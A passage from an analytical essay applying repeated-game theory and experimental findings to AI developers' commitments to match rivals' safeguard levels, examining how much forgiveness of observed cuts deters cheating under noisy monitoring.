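When players saw only their own signals, about a fifth of them used a running tally, the most common cooperative strategy. The tally starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, but stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the tally is below zero. Nobody seems to have used this strategy when information was accurate.

A tally of good and bad signals is a sensible way to judge whether a new bad signal is a false alarm. Suppose three-quarters of partners always cooperate, the rest always defect, and 10% of signals are wrong. A bad signal in the first round is then a false alarm 25% of the time, but a bad signal after two good ones is a false alarm 96% of the time. One good signal and one bad one cancel out, so a player only needs to remember the difference between the two counts.

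This works because false alarms and missed cuts were equally likely in the experiment. Among AI developers, missed cuts are probably more common, so a good signal is weaker evidence that a rival kept its safeguards. At the earlier example's rates of 5% for false alarms and 50% for missed cuts, it would take four quarters with no observed cut to outweigh one observed cut. A clause that gave a rival credit for its record should therefore give a quiet quarter much less weight than an observed cut, unless an outside check has confirmed that the safeguards were in place.

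### Giving back slightly more

Safeguards, unlike the moves in these games, can fall by a little or a lot, so a developer can forgive by making a smaller cut than the one it observed. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a computer tournament with noisy information in which similarly generous programs, which cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective, while tit-for-tat performed rather poorly. But a more general analysis in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* finds that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

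Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (2002), tested a small amount of such generosity on people. Participants decided how many coins to give a partner, which was really a computer program. One version of the program gave back the same number of coins it received, and another gave back one more. Sometimes an error meant that fewer coins arrived than the giver had intended. These errors reduced cooperation with the version that matched exactly, but not with the one that added a coin.

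To apply the same rule to safeguards, suppose that two developers, A and B, have safeguards at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that B slips to 6 for one round. If each matches the other's last level exactly, they take turns dropping to 6 indefinitely. If each adds a point to the level it saw, A answers with 7, B answers that with 8, A answers that with 9, and both are back at 10 in the fifth round.

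The extra point barely weakens deterrence, because B receives it whatever B does. Only the first point B cuts goes unanswered, so an opportunist could stay at 9 while A stayed at 10. Each further point B cuts still lowers A's safeguards by a point in the next round. Forgiving a fixed share of cuts weakens deterrence more, because it reduces the penalty for every cut.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above a rival's has the same form as this rule. A small margin can make up for single mistakes, but not for the steady decline in the earlier example, where two developers always underrated each other.

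Generosity may also protect trust. In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* (2009), Klapwijk and Van Lange had 204 people exchange parcel deliveries with a computer-controlled partner. A slow delivery cost the recipient more money than it earned the deliverer. A roadblock delayed the partner by seven seconds in none, two or four of the eight trials.

All participants knew that roadblocks could occur, but those whose partners hit roadblocks still trusted them less and judged them less moral. Averaged across all partners, the delays had no significant effect on cooperation. From this study and a second one, which compared generous, exactly matching and stingy partners, Klapwijk and Van Lange concluded that generous partners limited the damage from noise better than exact matchers did. Eight trials gave participants little time to exploit a generous partner, so the result is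 better evidence about repairing misunderstandings than about deterring cuts.

Only harmful errors occurred in the parcel and coin experiments. Van Lange and colleagues cite a 1996 computer simulation by Signorino in which such errors were more likely to start a cycle of retaliation than errors that made a player look more cooperative. This fits the earlier calculation that forgiveness helps more where false alarms are the main problem.

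### Would companies behave like students?

The laboratory players knew exactly how often errors occurred and what each outcome was worth to both sides, but developers know neither. A player who knows that one move in eight is an accident can work out when to forgive a partner. A developer has to estimate the accident rate, and if its estimate is too high, it will excuse a rival's deliberate cuts to safeguards.

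Developers may also be slow to learn from the results of their choices. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that random variation in payoffs made people much slower to learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could see each other's past moves perfectly. A developer's results vary for many reasons unrelated to its rivals' safeguards, and it cannot practise by starting again with new partners, as the Harvard players did about 11 times per session.

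Companies also face different stakes and have more time to decide than the Harvard players, who earned $22 on average and took 1.3 seconds over a typical decision. A company can spend weeks checking evidence, which should prevent some mistaken retaliation, but it can also use that time to plan how to cut its safeguards in a way that its rivals will excuse.

Companies are groups, and Van Lange and colleagues note that tit-for-tat is among the most effective ways to bring about cooperation between groups as well as individuals. This supports using reciprocity between companies. But the researchers also note that groups tend to compete with each other more than individuals do, so there is less reason to expect companies to be as lenient as individual students.

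Mistakes in the AI industry can also affect several developers at once, as the incidents involving Irregular did. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) study a related repeated game in which the players' signals about each other are correlated. The strength of the correlation depends on what both players do.

A single accident can do great harm in a conflict between states. Wu and Axelrod give the example of a South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people on board, and Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time. More patience over the first error would have prevented the deaths and the tension, but we can't tell from this case how patient the two sides could safely have been in general.

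Business cartels are a closer parallel in one respect, because their members are competing companies that each gain by secretly breaking an agreement. Their agreements harmed customers, whereas an agreement to keep safeguards would protect the public, but the practical problem is similar. Aoyagi and colleagues describe research on how cartels dealt with poor information. Joint sales agencies and industry associations helped by collecting and sharing data. Cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to make each member's sales known to the others, and members also bought from one another to transfer profits. These companies supplemented forgiveness with better information and with ways to compensate each other without abandoning the agreement.

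## Which features of the AI race shrink or remove the room for forgiveness?

A cartel member that cheats can expect real losses, because its partners sell in the same market and can undercut it. When an AI developer responds to a rival's safeguard cuts by cutting its own, it may hurt the rival much less. The forgiveness limit of 0.40 in the earlier example assumes that a rival saves 4 points by cutting its safeguards for a round and loses 10 when the other developer cuts. It also assumes that both developers expect to compete for a long time, and that each would gain by cutting while the other kept its safeguards. Any of these assumptions could be wrong in the AI race. The calculation also leaves out effects on the public.

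### A response that barely hurts

Under a safeguard-matching clause, a developer can threaten a rival only by lowering its own safeguards. With 10% false alarms, 20% missed cuts and a continuation weight of 0.95, even a strict clause will not deter the rival unless it would lose about 1.5 times as much from a response as it gains by cutting. If the rival gains 4 points by cutting, the forgiveness limit is 0.40 when it loses 10 points from a response and 0.25 when it loses 8, and no clause of this kind works when it loses only 6.

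A response can take customers from a rival and expose it to more danger. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause removes most of the danger, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If that judgement is right, the response hurts the rival only commercially, because OpenAI can release models sooner or run them more cheaply. A rival that gives its models away or sells to different customers may lose very little.

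In one laboratory game, matching a rival's unsafe development is too weak a response to deter it. The two companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) each earn 1 point a round if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Being unsafe therefore always raises a company's payoff by 1.4 points and lowers the other's by 0.4. The temptation ratio, which is the gain divided by the other company's loss, is 3.5, and matching cannot deter anyone when that ratio is above 1.

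Safety can still be worthwhile in this game because each unsafe round adds to the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. Two companies that always develop safely expect 59 points each. Two that never do expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so they do worse once the risk exceeds about 13%. Each company's risk depends only on its own choices, so a rival that responds with unsafe development does not increase it. The response can still do some harm by making the rival more likely to win the race and its prize, since an unsafe round advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by only 1, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game.

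With several rivals, one developer's response may be too weak even when the danger is shared. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. Racing laboratories cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

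Gan's formulas also give a rough temptation ratio, although the laboratories in the model choose their pace only once. Starting from the slow common pace, a laboratory that finishes a month earlier gains about 2.7% of its expected payoff, and each rival that does the same lowers that payoff by about 1.3%. The ratio is therefore 2 if one rival responds and 1 if both do. This is because the common pace is the best one for all three together, so a slight speed-up gains one laboratory exactly what the other two lose combined, and a response from only one of them cancels half the gain.

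Matching works better when the goal is less ambitious. At a faster common pace, with a 33% chance of catastrophe, the ratio would be about 0.85 with one responder and 0.42 with two. At the earlier error rates, deterrence requires a ratio below about 0.67, so the clause would work only if both rivals responded.

### When the next round counts for less

If the rival values the next round at 70% of the present one instead of 95%, the forgiveness limit in the example falls from 0.40 to 1 − 0.4/(0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.18. If the developer also learns of a cut one round later, the rival discounts the response twice, and even a strict clause fails. The table gives the limit for other combinations.

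| Continuation weight (δ) | Response in the next round | One round later | Two rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.11 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | None | None |

Developers can tolerate slow detection fairly well only if they are patient. With quarterly rounds, a weight of 0.7 means that next year counts for only about a quarter as much as this year. A real chance that the competition will soon end could lower the weight that far, though no ordinary interest rate would. If the weight would otherwise be 0.95, a 26% chance each quarter that the competition ends is enough to lower it to 0.7.

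### Leads that last

The example also assumes that a cut benefits the rival for only one round. If the time saved gives the rival a lasting lead, a later response may come too late. Suppose a single cut gives B 1 extra point in every later round. At a continuation weight of 0.95, that lead is worth 19 points, on top of the 4 that B saves immediately. A guaranteed one-round response reduces B's payoff by only 9.5 points.

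Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that for a state, being months behind on artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could mean being permanently left behind", in a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. He concluded that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race, because one side could break away too easily.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms can hold back despite this temptation. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and can slow down, stop or resume at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

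In one version, a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore builds a lead before its rival notices, and the rival cannot close the gap if both then race at top speed. Whether the firms can keep to the pace of safety research depends on the risk of disaster:

- When the risk is low, they cannot, however soon they see each other's models.
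- When it is intermediate, they can if the lag is short enough.
- When it is high, they can whatever the lag.

For example, suppose safety research moves half as fast as the firms can race. A firm's own racing raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's racing lowers them at 30%, and both firms discount the future at 20%. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the intermediate range of risk runs from 5% to 20% a year. At a risk of 6%, restraint lasts only if models stay hidden for less than about five months. At 10%, they can stay hidden for up to about 28 months. These inputs are illustrative, but a lag like the three to four months it took for the 2026 incidents to become public would be close to the five-month limit.

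Fudenberg and Koh sustain restraint in the intermediate range with a rule that allows no forgiveness. Each firm holds back until it sees any sign that its rival has sped up, and then races permanently. This works in their model because observations, though delayed, are always accurate. If each firm wrongly suspected the other in 10% of quarters, the arrangement would last only about five quarters on average.

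When firms can see each other's progress immediately, Fudenberg and Koh find a gentler solution. The leading firm waits for the other to catch up, as long as capability is not too far ahead of safety, and then both slow to the pace of safety research. This resembles contrition, since the leader gives up its advantage before cooperation resumes. When risk is high, each firm does best to hold back even after its rival has sped up, so it can forgive everything.

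### A last round in sight

As the expected end of the race approaches, a developer that cuts safeguards has less to fear from its rival's response. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 18 months, the same as Gan's model, for the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If both developers knew that the last of those six quarters would also be the last in which safeguards affected the outcome, the incentive to cut them would spread back to the first quarter, as in any repeated game with a known end.

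Uncertainty about the end date leaves some room for forgiveness in the early quarters. If the end is equally likely to come in any of the six quarters, the chance that another quarter will follow the first is five in six, and the forgiveness limit in the running example is about 0.28. The limit falls to 0.10 by the fourth quarter, and in the fifth even a strict response no longer deters a rival from cutting safeguards. These figures apply only if the developer's clause binds it to respond. If both developers expected to cut safeguards in the fifth quarter anyway, they would lose nothing by cutting them in the fourth, and cooperation would then fail in the earlier quarters too.

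Better monitoring may not solve this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage unstable. A clause could therefore work for several years and then fail in that final stage, when the stakes are highest.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

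So far, a developer has always gained by cutting safeguards while its rival kept them. Shared danger could change that. Suppose a cut gives a developer 2 points, but the first cut creates a danger that takes an average of 3 points from each developer. A second cut adds danger that takes only 1 more point from each.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A cuts** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

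The temptation payoff is now 2 instead of 5, so each developer does best by keeping its safeguards if the other keeps theirs and by cutting them if the other cuts. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The pattern fits OpenAI's argument for its marginal-risk clause, which is that a company's own safeguards prevent less of the total risk once someone else has an unprotected system.

In an assurance game, the forgiveness limit no longer constrains A. Even if A forgave everything, B would earn 3 points by keeping and only 2 by cutting. The danger is that a developer wrongly fears its rival will cut, because with these payoffs it expects to do better by cutting if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to keep. Two strict tit-for-tat players whose errors are equally likely in both directions would average only 1.5 points in the long run, losing half the value of cooperation, compared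 with a quarter under the original payoffs.

A developer could avoid some of this loss by asking how likely an alarm is to be right. In the earlier example, two-thirds of alarms were false, so a rival that set one off had probably kept its safeguards. If the rival was likely to continue doing so, the developer's best response would be to do nothing. Developers can make similar mistakes about capability. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in its own capability, which increases the risk.

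There are good arguments that the AI race is still a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for the situation described in "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies say that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Gan's model supports this reading, because a laboratory at the slow common pace would gain by speeding up even if the others did not. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, greater shared risk widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss, rather than deterring the race.

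The case for an assurance game rests partly on what company leaders say they want. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would call for a pause if he could be sure all his competitors would join. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this remark and report that Amodei agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that was sure its rivals had stopped would gain by continuing. However, endorsing a pause that nobody expects requires no sacrifice, and a company might support one and still break it.

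*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that supporters of racing underestimate its harm and overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that correctly understood its own interests would hold back more often than it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to Ruin* explains how both readings could be right at different times. A firm compares how fast further development would raise its profits with how fast it would add to the risk of disaster. If development would raise profits by 30% a year, the firm keeps going while the risk is below 30% a year, whatever its rival does. Above that level, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. A race could therefore begin as a prisoner's dilemma and become an assurance game as the technology grows more dangerous. But a firm that counts only its own losses would accept an enormous risk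 to everyone else before reaching that point.

### What happens when rivals see a stop too late?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The risk of disaster comes from whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and it disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has built, although they shrink if its rival continues. When the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will respond.

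With a delay, the first firm to stop loses ground and remains in danger until its rival finds out. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm wants to stop while the other is racing, so racing for ever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(risk − own gain + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × own gain).

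Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example uses rates of 1 for the risk, 0.5 for the gain from a firm's own progress, 0.25 for the loss from a rival's progress and 0.1 for discounting. If these are annual rates, racing becomes self-enforcing at an average delay of more than 15 years. If the discount rate is 1 instead, which gives the next quarter a weight of about 0.78, a delay of more than 18 months is enough. Patience matters here for the same reason as in the forgiveness formula.

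Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may never stop, whatever happens. Such a firm can stop first, or keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces the loss from stopping first, but it also makes waiting more attractive.

In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. They can still stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for the other, so both race for ever. Below seven months, a response comes soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Such low chances can be enough because a safe stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as racing for ever.

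Anthropic's matching commitment is similar to waiting for proof because it applies only once the company has strong evidence that its competitors are safe. If every developer adopted the same condition, better monitoring might leave them all waiting for each other.

In the model, no firm can resume development after stopping, so the model is of little use in deciding how to forgive a cut in safeguards. A real developer can restore its safeguards or lower them again, which gives it more chances to repair a mistake but also to cheat.

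### Can one developer slow the others by going slower itself?

A developer may be able to influence its rivals without threatening them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. With more firms, the industry spends more of its resources on speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, because a rival's catastrophe would harm them anyway.

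UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if a firm in this model convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This gives a developer a reason to forgive even if it never misjudges its rivals. If rivals respond to its restraint, promising to keep its safeguards may do more good than threatening to drop them, and a clause that often lets it drop them makes that promise less convincing.

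Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is large enough relative to the value each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three laboratories, more than 8 times with four, and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. If one laboratory slows down a great deal, the others slow down somewhat in Gan's main example, but the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

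Both models depend on rivals believing the commitment. Strong safeguards may not influence rivals if a developer keeps them private, and a developer may influence rivals by exaggerating its safeguards instead of strengthening them.

### What a response costs the public

When a developer responds to a rival's cut by lowering its own safeguards, it puts people at risk who had no part in the original cut. With a 10% false alarm rate, a strict developer, which matches every cut it observes, lowers its safeguards without cause about once in ten rounds, even if its rival never lowers its own. Over five years of quarterly decisions, that averages two needless cuts. Forgiving 40% of observed cuts would reduce the average to 1.2. If the rival also matches cuts, its responses add more.

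Even one needless cut in safeguards could matter. In an example from the AI Futures Project, each of three leading companies creates about a 1% risk of AI takeover per month under a regulatory limit. If such a cut doubled one company's risk for a quarter, it would add about three percentage points to the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

The harm from a response also depends on who makes it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced developer determines the risk, so a response from a developer far behind would add little risk. In Gan's model, however, every laboratory adds to the risk. A clause that treats all developers alike may therefore be most harmful when the leader uses it.

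These harms are a reason to forgive as much as deterrence allows. The forgiveness limit depends on what the rival gains and loses, so harm to the public doesn't change it. At any level of forgiveness below that limit, the rival has reason to keep its safeguards, and a stricter response only adds safeguard cuts caused by mistakes.

The contrary view is that a rival is more likely to cut safeguards deliberately when the threat is weak, and that deliberate cuts can do far more harm than occasional mistakes. In the earlier example of a misjudged temptation ratio, forgiveness of 0.4 led the rival to cut in every round, so the two developers would keep their safeguards in an average of 26% of rounds. With forgiveness of 0.2, both would still have reason to keep their safeguards, and the average would be 82%.

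Raising forgiveness from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore increases the average by about 8 percentage points, to 90%, if the threat still works, and lowers it by about 56 points if it doesn't. If all cuts harm the public equally, the extra forgiveness is worthwhile only when the chance of losing deterrence is below about one in eight.
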